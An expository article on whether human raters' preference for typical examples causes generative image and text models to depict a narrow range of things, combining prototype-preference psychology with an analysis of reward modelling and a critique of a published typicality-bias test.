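# Rater preference for typical examples and the narrowing of what generative models depict

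## What typicality means and how ratings shape a generative model

A text-to-image model is a program that produces pictures from a written prompt. The prompt "a bird" is underspecified because it leaves open the species, pose and setting, and more than ten thousand living species would satisfy it. Yet someone who enters it repeatedly may get much the same picture each time, such as a small songbird on a branch. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) reports "surprisingly little visual variation" among images generated repeatedly from one fixed prompt in two openly available models.

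Raters, the people whom developers pay or invite to judge model outputs, may be one reason a model keeps returning the songbird. Developers adjust their models so that the outputs score well with raters. If raters even slightly prefer the most familiar member of a category, this training could make the model depict that member consistently, and penguins and hornbills would disappear from its pictures. Researchers use the term typicality bias for a preference for the more typical of two outputs that do the task equally well. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed this bias as a cause of narrowing in text models, where narrowing means a fall in the variety of what a model shows. Its example is a model that answers five requests for a joke about coffee with the same joke each time.

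The explanation leans heavily on the word "typical", which psychologists have studied since the 1970s.

### Categories with a centre and an edge

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that people see some members of an everyday category as better examples of it than others. An older view in philosophy and psychology holds that a thing is either in a category or not, so a penguin, having feathers and a beak, is exactly as much a bird as a robin is. Rosch (1975), in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, gave 209 students lists of 50 to 60 members for each of ten categories, including birds. The students rated each member from 1, a very good example of their idea of the category, to 7, a very poor example or not a member at all.

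They agreed to a remarkable degree. Rosch split the students at random into halves, and the average ratings of the halves correlated at .97 or higher. Students from the west and east coasts of the United States matched at .92 or higher. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of the students gave the top item a 1. (All of them were native English speakers taking psychology classes in one country, so the agreement may not extend much further than that.)

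In the standard example, the robin is near the centre of the category "bird" and the penguin is near its edge. According to a psychology textbook, TRU Pressbooks' *8.1 The Elements of Cognition*, someone told there is a bird in the yard will probably picture something small and robin-like. So a model that depicts a songbird when prompted for "a bird" gives many people roughly what they had in mind.

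Rosch's instructions also told the students that the judgement "has nothing to do with how well you like the thing". A person may want to own a Pekinese and still think a retriever is a more typical dog. Her ratings therefore measure typicality alone, and separate experiments are needed to test whether people also like typical things more.

*Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) looked to shared attributes to explain why some members of a category, such as the robin among birds, seem more typical than others. Rosch and Mervis asked 400 students to list the attributes of 120 everyday items, twenty from each of six categories such as fruit and vehicles. An attribute's weight was the number of items in the category that had it, and an item's score was the sum of its attributes' weights. If sixteen of the twenty vehicles have wheels, wheels add 16 to the score of each of those vehicles,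 while an attribute that only the elevator has adds 1. Items with high scores tended to be the ones that earlier raters had called the best examples. The best examples also had the least overlap with other categories. Almost no attributes were shared by every item in a category, and the few that were could be uninformative, such as "you eat it" for fruit.

The six categories did not include birds, but the same reasoning applies to them. Like many other birds, a robin is small, flies, perches and sings, while a penguin has none of these traits.

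### Frequent, average or iconic

In ordinary speech, "typical" can mean most common, closest to the average, or easiest to recognize. Among birds, a different species fits each meaning. The chicken is the most numerous bird on Earth, but people do not rate it as highly typical, and *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) uses this contrast to separate frequency from typicality. The robin is close to the average in Rosch and Mervis's sense. The flamingo is neither common nor average, but people who have never seen one outside a zoo recognize it by its outline.

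A picture like the flamingo one is an iconic depiction, meaning that distinctive or exaggerated features make it easy to recognize. An iconic example may not be an average one, because few other members share a distinctive feature, so it adds little to a score based on shared attributes.

Researchers who write about typicality in AI measure different things. Zhang and colleagues use the probability that a language model assigns to a text before any training on ratings, which is closest to frequency. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, take contrasts such as robin and penguin from the tradition Rosch began. *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026) describes a method for extracting a single realistic picture that represents an image model's average of a concept. A finding about one kind of typicality may not hold for the others.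 Raters who favoured frequent or average birds would push a model toward chickens or robins, while raters who favoured iconic birds would push it toward flamingos.

A model learns from pictures, and how often people photograph and caption a kind of bird may not match how common that bird is.

### From captioned pictures to a finished model

Developers make a model in stages, and a pull toward the typical could enter at any of them.

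Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. Image models train on captioned pictures, about five billion of them for one version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models. Most of the image models discussed here are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture step by step until only noise is left, and the model learns to reverse the process with the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and works backwards. A text model instead learns to predict the next piece of text. Both kinds of model pick up the skew in their data before raters are involved. If most pictures captioned "bird" show a bird on a branch, most of the model's pictures of birds will too.

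The developer then fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on a smaller set of outputs worth imitating, such as well-written answers for a text model or attractive pictures for an image model. Which examples are included depends on the taste of the people who select them, or on the criteria of the program that does.

The developer then collects ratings. A rater typically sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one or gives each a score. The records of these choices are called preference data. Raters don't see the model's other outputs, so a rater who compares one robin with one penguin cannot tell that the model has already drawn a thousand robins.

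People also find variety hard to judge when they see whole sets of pictures. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) showed people two sets of images and asked which was more diverse. On a small test with known answers, they were right 26.7% of the time for sets of eight, no better than chance. Naming the attribute to look at, such as colour or material, raised this to 53.3%. Having people count the variants first raised it to 77.9%, but ordinary rating tasks include none of these steps.

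Asking people about every new output would be far too slow, so the developer trains a reward model, a second model that predicts the score raters would give. To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a single score $r$, and the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

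The chance that a rater prefers one picture to another depends only on the gap between their scores, and is one half when the scores are equal. Suppose a picture of a robin scores 1.4 and an equally well-made picture of a penguin scores 1.0. The gap is 0.4 and $e^{-0.4}$ is about 0.67, so the chance that a rater chooses the robin is about 1/(1 + 0.67), or 0.60.

In training, the developer starts with the raters' choices and adjusts the reward model until its scores predict them, so a 60–40 split in favour of the robin becomes a gap of about 0.4 between the two scores. The reason for the split can't be recovered from the gap, because sharper feathers and a more familiar bird can produce the same one. The gap is also the same whether a hundred raters each choose the robin 60% of the time, or sixty always choose the robin and forty always choose the penguin.

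The last stage is preference training. The model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A penalty keeps the new model close to the reference model, meaning the model as it stood before this stage, and the strength of the penalty helps decide how far a gap of 0.4 changes the finished product. (Some methods skip the separate reward model and train on the recorded choices directly.)

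### Narrow defaults and typical substitutions

A model can fail in two ways that are easy to confuse. It has a narrow default if it keeps depicting the same thing when the prompt doesn't specify what to show. It makes a typical substitution if the prompt asks for something less usual and it depicts the typical thing anyway.

Image models' narrow defaults are well documented. Baryshnikov and Ryabinin (2023), in *Hypernymy Understanding Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models via WordNet Hierarchy*, gave the example of a model that draws only one breed when asked for a dog. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, counted attributes across 720,000 images from twelve models. They scored variety from 0, where every image shares one value of an attribute such as shape, to 1, where all the values are equally common. No model scored above 0.64, and in one example 98% of the cookies were round.

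For birds, the closest measurement comes from Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, and it concerns posture, not species. All four models they tested mostly drew perched birds when the prompt did not mention posture. They also mostly drew passenger planes and wooden tables. (The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not fit current ones.)

Teotia and colleagues usefully measured defaults and requests separately. Their Does-It score is high when a model varies an attribute without being asked, and their Can-It score is high when it produces the attribute named in the prompt. At least one of the models that drew perched birds by default drew flying ones on request, so its default was narrow but it did not substitute a perched bird for the flying one requested. Other requests failed. For example, all the models drew pillows when asked for a bed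 without them.

The scores can even move in opposite directions. Teotia and colleagues varied only the guidance scale of one model, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. Raising it from 2.0 to 7.5 lowered the Does-It score from 0.839 to 0.802 and raised the Can-It score from 0.261 to 0.315. The model followed requests better but varied less without specific instructions. Evidence of a narrow default is therefore weak evidence of substitution, and vice versa. A model that fails a request also does not always fall back on what is typical. One model drew birds with closed wings without being asked but struggled to do so when asked.

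Programs that score images can make an error similar to substitution. In an example from Roy and colleagues, the prompt calls for an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. One picture shows a cockroach and gets the branch right, while the other shows a cat and gets the branch wrong. A program that scores the cat at least as high as the cockroach gives typicality more weight than the prompt. Training a model to score well on such a program would encourage substitution.

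Guidance narrowed a model's defaults without any new ratings, so raters may not be the cause whenever a model's defaults are narrow. Training data can also narrow them. Rassin and colleagues attribute much of the narrowing to captions that say "cookie" without mentioning the shape. Teotia and colleagues trained a model on a single public set of captioned images and found a correlation of 0.85 between the attributes common in those images and the attributes the model drew by default. Flying birds were an exception, fairly common in the training images but missing from the model's defaults. I'm wary of blaming raters for that gap, because this model learned only from the captioned images.

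For ratings to explain the songbird, each of the following has to hold:

1. People like typical examples more than unusual ones, at least under the conditions in which raters work.
2. Raters act on that liking, and choose the more typical of two outputs that are equally good at the task.
3. Raters share an idea of what is typical, or developers mostly recruit raters who do.
4. Reward models and other automatic judges, the programs that score outputs in place of people, pick up the lean.
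5. Preference training enlarges the lean instead of merely passing it on.
6. Models show less variety after preference training than before it, and by more than their data, captions and settings can explain.

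## Why people tend to like typical examples, and when they do not

Psychologists call a liking for typical members of a category over unusual ones the prototype preference effect. *The Architecture of Prototype Preferences* (Vogel, Ingendahl and Winkielman, 2020) traces it back to 1879, when Francis Galton merged photographs of criminals into one portrait and people liked the blend more than the original faces. Raters can explain the songbird only if they have some preference of this kind. The preference is hard to test on songbirds because, although a robin is typical, many people have also seen far more robins than hornbills and may like robins for other reasons. Researchers therefore often invent categories that nobody has feelings about yet.

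### Dot patterns that students learned to sort

Winkielman, Halberstadt and colleagues (2006), in *Prototypes Are Attractive Because They Are Easy on the Mind*, invented two categories called "Acks" and "Blubs". Each began as a prototype of eight dots placed at random on a 30-by-30 grid. A formula moved the dots to produce members of the category at four levels of distortion. At the lowest level, each dot had a 75% chance of staying where it was. At the highest, every dot moved, on average by about two and a half times its own size. The students never saw the prototypes.

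Sixty-eight students first looked at 80 labelled patterns to learn two categories, Acks and Blubs. They then rated the attractiveness of 120 new patterns on a ten-point scale, and sorted the same 120 into the two categories as fast as they could. Sorting speed measured processing fluency, the ease with which a person perceives or classifies something. Another 66 students did the same with patterns distorted from a square and a diamond, and some of them sorted before they rated.

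| Correlation between | Random dots | Square and diamond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| distortion and sorting time | .45 | .66 |
| distortion and attractiveness | −.37 | −.80 |
| sorting time and attractiveness | −.48 | −.78 |
| distortion and attractiveness, with sorting time held constant | −.20 | −.62 |

The students were faster at sorting patterns close to the prototype and found them more attractive. It made no difference whether the instructions asked how attractive a pattern was "for an Ack" or simply how attractive it was.

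The bottom row of the table shows how much of the preference fluency can account for. Write $d$ for distortion, $a$ for attractiveness and $t$ for sorting time. The correlation between distortion and attractiveness with sorting time held constant is

$$r_{da \cdot t} = \frac{r_{da} - r_{dt}\,r_{at}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{dt}^2)(1 - r_{at}^2)}}$$

For the random dots this is (−.37 + .45 × .48) divided by about .78, or −.20. About half of the original correlation therefore remains for the random dots, and more than three quarters for the square and diamond. If typical patterns pleased people only because they were quick to sort, the result would be close to zero. Winkielman and colleagues suggest that symmetry may account for some of the remainder, and that a distorted square may look unattractive because it is a poor example of a square.

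The researchers calculated the large correlation of −.80 from each pattern's average ratings across all the students. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between individuals, so one student's choice between two patterns would be much less predictable.

A student might also score a pattern as attractive only because it is a good example of an Ack. Rosch had to warn her students against the opposite mistake, rating something as a good example because they liked it. Winkielman and colleagues checked for this by recording muscle activity in the faces of 21 other students. The students saw fifteen distorted versions of a prototype for one second each, and then the prototype itself for the first time. The cheek muscle used in smiling was more active when they saw this prototype than when they saw the prototype of a category they had not studied. The difference appeared within a second, well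 before anyone gave a rating, and the students also said they liked the pattern more. Winkielman and colleagues call the preference "genuine, if mild", which seems about right.

### Faces, birds and chairs

The preference for typical examples has been studied longest in faces. Rhodes (2006), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Facial Beauty*, pooled earlier studies and found that people across cultures are attracted to average male and female faces. *Facial Attractiveness* mentions the same preference in Japan, in China and among an Indigenous group in a remote part of Paraguay.

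The preference extends to animals and some consumer goods. Halberstadt and Rhodes, in *The Attractiveness of Nonface Averages* (2000), found a strong relationship between averageness and attractiveness for dogs, wristwatches and birds. In *It's not just average faces that are attractive* (2003), they tested birds, fish and cars, and separated the effect of averageness from the effect of how familiar each picture seemed. Averageness itself still gave birds and fish some appeal, but not cars, so people may have liked average cars only because they seemed familiar.

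According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Two Faces of Attractiveness*, Halberstadt has said that every study has found that people prefer average faces. Some studies of other things have not found a preference for typical examples. In *Neural processing of prototypicality and simplicity of product design*, Cho, Yoon and Park (2024) showed 19 people outline drawings of 56 chairs and 56 computer speakers, which four design experts had sorted into typical and untypical, simple and complex. Typicality had no significant effect on which designs people preferred. Participants took about a tenth of a second longer to rate designs that were both untypical and complex, so the drawings differed in fluency without a matching difference in liking. With 19 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small preference, but it would probably have detected a large one.

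Diel and Lewis (2022), in *The deviation-from-familiarity effect*, used "greebles", computer-made figures with a body and four protruding parts. They blended several greebles into averages and asked 44 students to rate them. The averages had at most a slight advantage, and it was no larger among students who had spent five days learning to tell greebles apart than among those who had never seen one. Diel and Lewis suspect that any advantage arose because blending smoothed the surfaces. Smoothing could also affect the results of other experiments that make averages by blending pictures, but not those that use the dot patterns.

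### Four explanations for the preference

One evolutionary explanation is that people evolved to avoid unusual examples. An unusual face might be a sign of poor health, so ancestors who preferred average-looking mates would have had more surviving children. Winkielman and colleagues point out that the link between average faces and health is fairly weak. Health also can't explain why people prefer typical wristwatches. Avoiding odd-looking mates may contribute to the preference for typical faces, and perhaps for typical animals, but it can't be the general cause.

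Familiarity is a better candidate, because people come to like a neutral thing more as they see it more often (the mere exposure effect). But more exposure doesn't always increase liking. *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004) describes an experiment in which liking rose over the first nine exposures. After 27 exposures, it had risen further if the repetition was hard to notice, and fallen if it was obvious. Familiarity with a particular picture also doesn't explain the dot results. The students in the muscle experiment liked a prototype they had never seen, while a single earlier look at a distorted pattern had no reliable effect on how much they liked it. If familiarity explains their preference, they would have to be responding to the prototype's resemblance to all the patterns they had seen.

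Reber and colleagues argue that people like typical, repeated, symmetrical and high-contrast things because of their fluency, meaning that they are easy to process. This ease feels mildly good, and people take the feeling for a quality of the thing itself. Some of the evidence comes from experiments that changed how easy a picture was to process without changing the picture. In one, the researchers flashed a faint outline, too briefly for anyone to notice, before a picture of an everyday object. When the outline matched the picture, people recognized the object faster and liked the picture more. In another, people liked pictures most after a matching word, such as "dog" before a dog, somewhat less after a related word, such as "key" before a lock, and least after an unrelated word, such as "snow" before a desk. So ease can raise liking by itself. These experiments don't show that ease is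 the main reason people like prototypes, and in the dot experiments it accounted for only part of the preference.

The last explanation is that people judge a thing partly by what they associate with its category. Someone who learns that a raspberry is a fruit expects it to be sweet, and people expect this more confidently of typical fruits than of unusual ones. Vogel and colleagues reasoned that feelings about a category should likewise carry over more strongly to its typical members. People would then like typical members more than unusual ones if the category is pleasant, but less if it is unpleasant. Under the other three explanations, people should like the typical member more in both cases.

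### Categories with unpleasant associations

Vogel and colleagues tested this by showing patterns from one category, Acks or Blubs, beside pleasant photographs, such as a puppy, and patterns from the other beside unpleasant photographs, such as dental treatment. The prototypes did not appear at this stage. The students then rated how much they liked each prototype and some of the distorted patterns, on a scale from 1 to 9.

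In the first experiment, with 96 students, the prototype of the pleasant category scored 6.30 and a distorted pattern that was equally new to the students scored 6.00. In the unpleasant category, the prototype scored lower than the distorted pattern, at 4.01 compared with 4.20. Another 80 students did the task without category labels or any mention of categories. They gave the pleasant prototype 6.22 and the distorted pattern 5.81. In the unpleasant category, they gave the prototype 3.35 and the distorted pattern 3.68. None of the three experiments found an overall preference for typical patterns.

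These effects are small, with *d* (the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores) around 0.1 in either direction. Researchers conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small. The photographs mattered far more. Patterns from the pleasant category scored at least two points higher than those from the unpleasant one.

The third experiment, with 57 people, added a sorting task to measure fluency. People sorted typical patterns faster in both categories, by about 32 milliseconds for each step towards the prototype. In the pleasant category, patterns that were quicker to sort were also better liked. In the unpleasant category they were less liked. (The overall fall in liking for typical members of the unpleasant category was not statistically significant this time, though it was in the right direction.)

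This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that people like whatever is easy to process. Vogel and colleagues allow that ease may give some pleasure, which stronger associations then override. To explain why so many studies find a preference for typical members of neutral categories, they suggest that everyday surroundings are mildly pleasant and that unfamiliar things pick up a little of that pleasantness as people get used to them. Their experiments had no neutral category, so this remains a guess.

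Reber and colleagues mention an unpublished experiment by Halberstadt with a conflicting result, in which people rated typical guns as more attractive than unusual guns. Its use of real objects is a strength, but not everyone finds guns unpleasant, and "attractive for a gun" may just mean a good example of one. The three published experiments deserve more weight.

### The ideal, the interesting and the expert eye

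Even when a category is pleasant, people don't always like the average best. *The Role of Familiarity for Representations in Norm-Based Face Space* (Faerber, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2016) cites a result by Perrett, who averaged 60 faces and then averaged only the 15 most attractive of them. People found the second blend more attractive. This suggests that averaging makes faces more attractive, but that faces can also become more attractive by moving away from the average in a particular direction.

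Faerber and colleagues also found that more typical faces can be less attractive. They took four internationally famous men, including David Beckham and Leonardo DiCaprio, and computed an "anti-face" for each, which differs from the average face by the same amount in the opposite direction. If Beckham's jaw were wider than average, his anti-face's jaw would be narrower than average by the same amount. The 24 German students who rated the faces found the famous ones less typical than the anti-faces, but more attractive, likeable and trustworthy. Four faces is a very small sample, and film stars and footballers are not a random one. Still, the students preferred the familiar faces to the more typical ones.

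Reber and colleagues note that people sometimes recognize a caricature more easily than an accurate picture, because it stresses the features that matter and drops the rest. If people like pictures because they are easy to recognize, they could like an iconic depiction more than an average one. Raters might then favor a distinctive bird such as a flamingo, as well as a typical one such as a robin.

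People also tend to like more interesting pictures. In *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation* (Husselman, Filho and colleagues, 2024), liking rose steadily across graffiti that an earlier group had judged to be of low, moderate and high interest. Husselman and colleagues favour a two-stage theory, in which an immediate reaction depends on how easy the picture is to take in, and a slower one depends on whether the viewer finds something worth working out. In an earlier experiment that they review, people rated complex abstract paintings as more beautiful than simple ones, but only when they could readily make sense of them. Other studies variously find that liking rises with complexity, falls with it, or peaks in the middle.

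People's goals also affect whether they prefer typical examples. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* (Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman, 2024) revises the fluency theory that Winkielman helped propose twenty years earlier, giving more weight to goals and expectations. They describe research in which people in an exploratory frame of mind preferred unusual patterns to typical ones, while a comparison group did not. In another experiment, people liked androgynous faces when they only had to spot a face, but disliked the same faces when they had to sort them into male and female. Androgynous faces are typical of human faces but not of men's or women's faces, so how well they fit depended on which categories the task used.

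A person has to know a category well before a departure from it looks like a mistake. Diel and Lewis also showed their students greebles with the parts in the wrong places. Students new to greebles found these about as attractive as the normal ones, while those with five days of training found them clearly less attractive (*d* = 0.68) and much more uncanny. Knowledge can also weaken the preference for typical things. Reber and colleagues report that musical novices prefer standard chord progressions while experts do not, perhaps because training makes complicated music easier to follow.

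### Whether people need something to compare

Raters usually see two outputs together, so it matters whether people like an output more because it is easy to process or only because it is easier than the one beside it. *Everything's Relative?* (Forster, Gerger and Leder, 2015) tested this with line drawings of everyday objects, such as a dog or a spoon, each shown for less than half a second. Some drawings were clear, and others were overlaid with visual noise.

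In the first experiment, 32 people saw only clear drawings and 32 saw only noisy ones. The people with clear drawings found them easier to see but did not like them better. Their average ratings ran from 3.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 to 4.1 for the noisy drawings. In the second experiment, 33 people saw both kinds, and the clear drawings scored between 4.2 and 4.4 and the noisy ones between 3.1 and 3.3. In both experiments, every participant saw some drawings for longer than others, and people tended to like drawings more when they had longer to look.

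So in these experiments, ease raised liking only when the same person saw both easier and harder pictures. But the drawings appeared one at a time and differed in clarity, not typicality, so nobody chose between a typical and an unusual picture side by side. The dot experiments are consistent with this account, since every student saw patterns at several levels of distortion, but they had no comparison group that saw only one level.

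### What to expect from raters

None of these experiments involved ratings of model outputs, so everything from here on is inference.

Raters should lean towards the typical, but only slightly. Suppose two pictures are equally well made and raters like the typical one more by a *d* of 0.13, as they did the prototype in Vogel's first pleasant category. If the ratings vary independently and follow a bell curve, the typical picture will score higher about 54% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model that is a gap of roughly 0.15, well below the 0.4 in the earlier example of the robin and the penguin. The preference might be stronger for robins, which people see throughout their lives, than for dot patterns seen for a few minutes. But a clear difference in quality should usually outweigh it.

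The preference for typical pictures should be stronger when raters compare pictures than when they score a single one, if Forster's result for clarity also holds for typicality. It may also be stronger when raters work fast. Reber and colleagues report that people preferred high-contrast shapes after looking for a few seconds at most, but that the preference was gone by ten seconds. A rater hurrying through hundreds of pairs is closer to the shorter viewing time. The prompt could also strengthen the preference, because raters generally read it before they judge. If the word "bird" makes people readier to see a robin than a penguin, it helps the robin in the same way that the word "dog" helped the dog.

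A more specific prompt should change which picture raters favour. Although an emperor penguin is an atypical bird, it is a typical penguin, so raters given the prompt "a penguin" should prefer it to a rarer penguin species. Instructions to look for originality could weaken or reverse the preference for typical examples, much as the exploratory frame of mind did.

The preference for typical examples should shrink or reverse when the subject is unpleasant. Raters comparing two pictures for "a spider" might prefer the less typical one because it looks less like the spiders they dread. If raters preferred typical pictures of spiders and dental surgery as strongly as typical pictures of puppies, that would suggest another cause, such as raters treating the typical picture as the more accurate answer to the prompt.

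Raters may also prefer an ideal to an average, especially in pictures of people. Training on their choices could then narrow the faces a model depicts towards unusually good-looking ones.

People like things less when they notice they are seeing them again and again. This is unlikely to offset raters' preference for typical examples, because a rater who judges one pair of bird images and then a pair of bridge images has little chance to tire of robins. Someone who later enters the prompt "a bird" twenty times could tire of them.

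## The test for a typicality bias in text ratings

If people prefer typical things as slightly as the dot-pattern experiments suggest, the preference should be undetectable in a single rating but should show up across thousands. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in existing ratings of written answers. Their result is the main direct evidence that ratings contain a typicality bias.

### Pairs of equally correct answers

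The scores come from HelpSteer, a public dataset of answers to written prompts. According to *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 contractors in the United States scored the answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, using guidelines that defined every level of each scale. Because the contractors scored answers instead of choosing between them, Zhang and colleagues paired answers to the same prompt and treated the one with the higher helpfulness score as the rater's choice.

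Correct answers are usually more helpful than wrong ones, and they may also be more typical. To control for correctness, Zhang and colleagues kept only the 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same correctness score.

The test measures typicality with a base model, which is a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further. The model reads the prompt and then the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to the next token in the answer, which is high for conventional wording and low for odd wording. The average of the logarithms of these probabilities is the answer's log-likelihood per token. An average of −1.0 corresponds to a probability of about 0.37 per token, and −1.6 to about 0.20.

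Zhang and colleagues assumed that a rater's score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has three parts:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is, $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its log-likelihood under the base model, and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise that depends only on the prompt. The test concerns the weight $\alpha$, which is zero if raters ignore typicality and positive if they give typical answers extra credit beyond their usefulness.

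Subtracting one answer's score from the other's removes the noise, because both answers share a prompt. It also removes true usefulness if equally correct answers are equally useful. The gap between scores in the Bradley–Terry formula then becomes $\alpha \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is one answer's log-likelihood per token minus the other's. Zhang and colleagues found the value of $\alpha$ that best predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness score. It was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Both estimates are at least seven standard errors above zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

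The reported figures imply that two answers typically differed by about 0.6 in log-likelihood per token (one standard deviation), roughly the gap between the probabilities of 0.37 and 0.20 above. With a gap of that size, the more typical answer had the higher helpfulness score about 59% of the time, rising to about two thirds with a gap twice as large. In a Bradley–Terry model, the 59% corresponds to a score gap of 0.35 to 0.39, almost as large as the 0.4 in the robin and penguin example.

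If two answers have the same helpfulness score, neither wins, so the 59% presumably covers only pairs with different scores. Counting each tie as half a win would bring the figure closer to 50%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the test on 28,283 pairs, including pairs with different correctness scores, and added the difference in correctness to the equation. The estimates fell only a little, to 0.46 and 0.49. So the association doesn't depend on the particular pairs they selected.

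### Four more datasets

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues report a simpler check. They drew 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and counted how often the preferred answer was also the more likely one under each of five base models. The rate expected by chance is 50%.

| Dataset | Who supplied the preferences | Preferred answer more likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | people | 51.6–56.4% |
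| HelpSteer2 | people | 56.2–60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | a mixture of sources | 58.8–61.7% |

The paper's text gives the excess over chance as 4 to 12 percentage points, but the two lowest figures for the summaries are only 1.6 and 2.4 points above chance. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about two points, so the lowest figure could easily be due to chance.

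Only two of the datasets consist entirely of human judgements, and one of these, the summaries, has the weakest effect. UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model, which may favour predictable text for reasons that don't apply to people. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that language models acting as judges score predictable text higher than people do.

This check also doesn't control for correctness or anything else. If people prefer better answers, and better answers are more predictable, the preferred answer will be the likelier one more than half the time even if nobody cares about typicality. Zhang and colleagues note that this rate tends to be higher for larger base models and treat that as a stronger typicality effect. But larger models may be better at predicting good answers.

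### How length gets into likelihood

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, had already measured nearly the same quantity for a different purpose. They tested whether preference-trained models gave the preferred answer a higher likelihood. For four such models on one dataset, the result depended on how they dealt with length. The preferred answer was more likely in 53% or 54% of pairs when they averaged over tokens, but in only 40% to 42% when they used the probability of the whole answer.

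The reversal occurs because every extra token multiplies an answer's total probability by a number below one, so long answers have low totals, yet people often prefer the longer answer. Averaging removes this penalty, which makes it the more sensible choice for measuring typicality, but it can introduce an error in the other direction.

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) ran into this error while scoring short stories. The opening tokens of a text are the hardest to predict, and they make up much of a short text's average. One model's entire story was the word "Silence", which looked extremely unusual only because it was so short. They corrected the worst of the error by giving the base model the prompt before the story. Zhang and colleagues' measure also takes the prompt into account, but a base model still has more context for predicting the later tokens of a longer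 answer. Longer answers could therefore have higher averages, and if raters also find them more helpful, $\alpha$ would be positive even if no rater preferred typical text.

Raters do often prefer longer answers. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) tested how well length alone separates preferred from rejected answers in three preference datasets, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results were 0.59, 0.61 and 0.67, at least as good as most of the likelihood figures in the table above, though for different datasets. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.26 between helpfulness and verbosity in HelpSteer itself. The regressions Zhang and colleagues report include no term for length, so they can't rule out that length explains part of the effect.

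The equation for the rater's score uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer, but the estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 are weights on the average log-likelihood per token. HelpSteer answers average about 500 characters, or perhaps a hundred tokens, so the same preference expressed as a weight on the whole log-likelihood would be roughly a hundred times smaller. This difference matters when using the estimates to predict the effect of training.

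### Equal correctness is not equal quality

The test uses a correctness score to measure everything that makes an answer useful. In HelpSteer, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.85, so correctness leaves about a quarter of the variation in helpfulness unexplained. The test attributes the part of this remainder that a base model's likelihoods predict to typicality, but some of that part surely reflects real merit. Helpfulness also has a correlation of 0.63 with coherence, and a correct answer can still be badly organized, ungrammatical or hard to follow. A base model will usually give clumsy prose a lower likelihood than clear prose, and a rater asked about helpfulness is right to give it a lower score.

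A likely answer may also stick more closely to the task. HelpSteer prompts average about 2,500 characters, long enough that many probably include a passage to summarize or answer questions about. Given such a prompt, a base model will assign a higher likelihood to an answer that follows the passage than to one that departs from it, so likelihood would partly measure relevance.

The reported figures suggest that likelihood may track quality. Likelihood differences vary about twice as widely across all 28,283 pairs as across the equally correct ones. So answers that differ in correctness also tend to differ more in likelihood, as expected if mistakes and unusual wording often go together.

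The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Nik Khah and Bahreini could not finish. They wanted pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality, all written by one model for matching prompts. Asking the model for an improbable story did not make its stories less predictable. Raising its sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, made them less predictable, but in one story a river "hasn't existed for centuries" and, a paragraph later, has only just vanished from a map. The researchers also tried choosing the least predictable of the model's ordinary stories, but found similar breaks in logic.

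Nik Khah and Bahreini then read eight pairs of stories without knowing which story in each pair was more predictable. They judged the more predictable story better in six pairs, and also more creative in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones. Eight pairs and two readers, who were also the researchers, can't establish how often readers prefer the more predictable story. But the pairs show how a careful reader with no preference for typical text could still choose the more predictable story most of the time.

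Likelihood also fails as a measure of quality when it is very high. Repetitive text is very easy to predict, and Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work in which the quality of generated text fell at both ends of the likelihood range. Likelihood is also an imperfect measure of typicality, because a paragraph that repeats one sentence ten times is easy to predict but not typical.

An obvious next step would be to add HelpSteer's coherence and verbosity scores to the regression. HelpSteer2, a later dataset with the same five attributes, would be even better for repeating the test. Its helpfulness scores correlate at only 0.06 with verbosity, so length could explain much less. Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer2 only in the simpler check, which they chose because most of the four datasets lack separate scores for correctness and helpfulness.

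### Rewriting answers to isolate one feature

Adding terms to a regression controls only for features that have been measured. A stronger method is to change one feature of an answer, keep the rest the same, and see whether people's preferences change. Researchers have done this for length, formatting and jargon, but apparently not for typicality.

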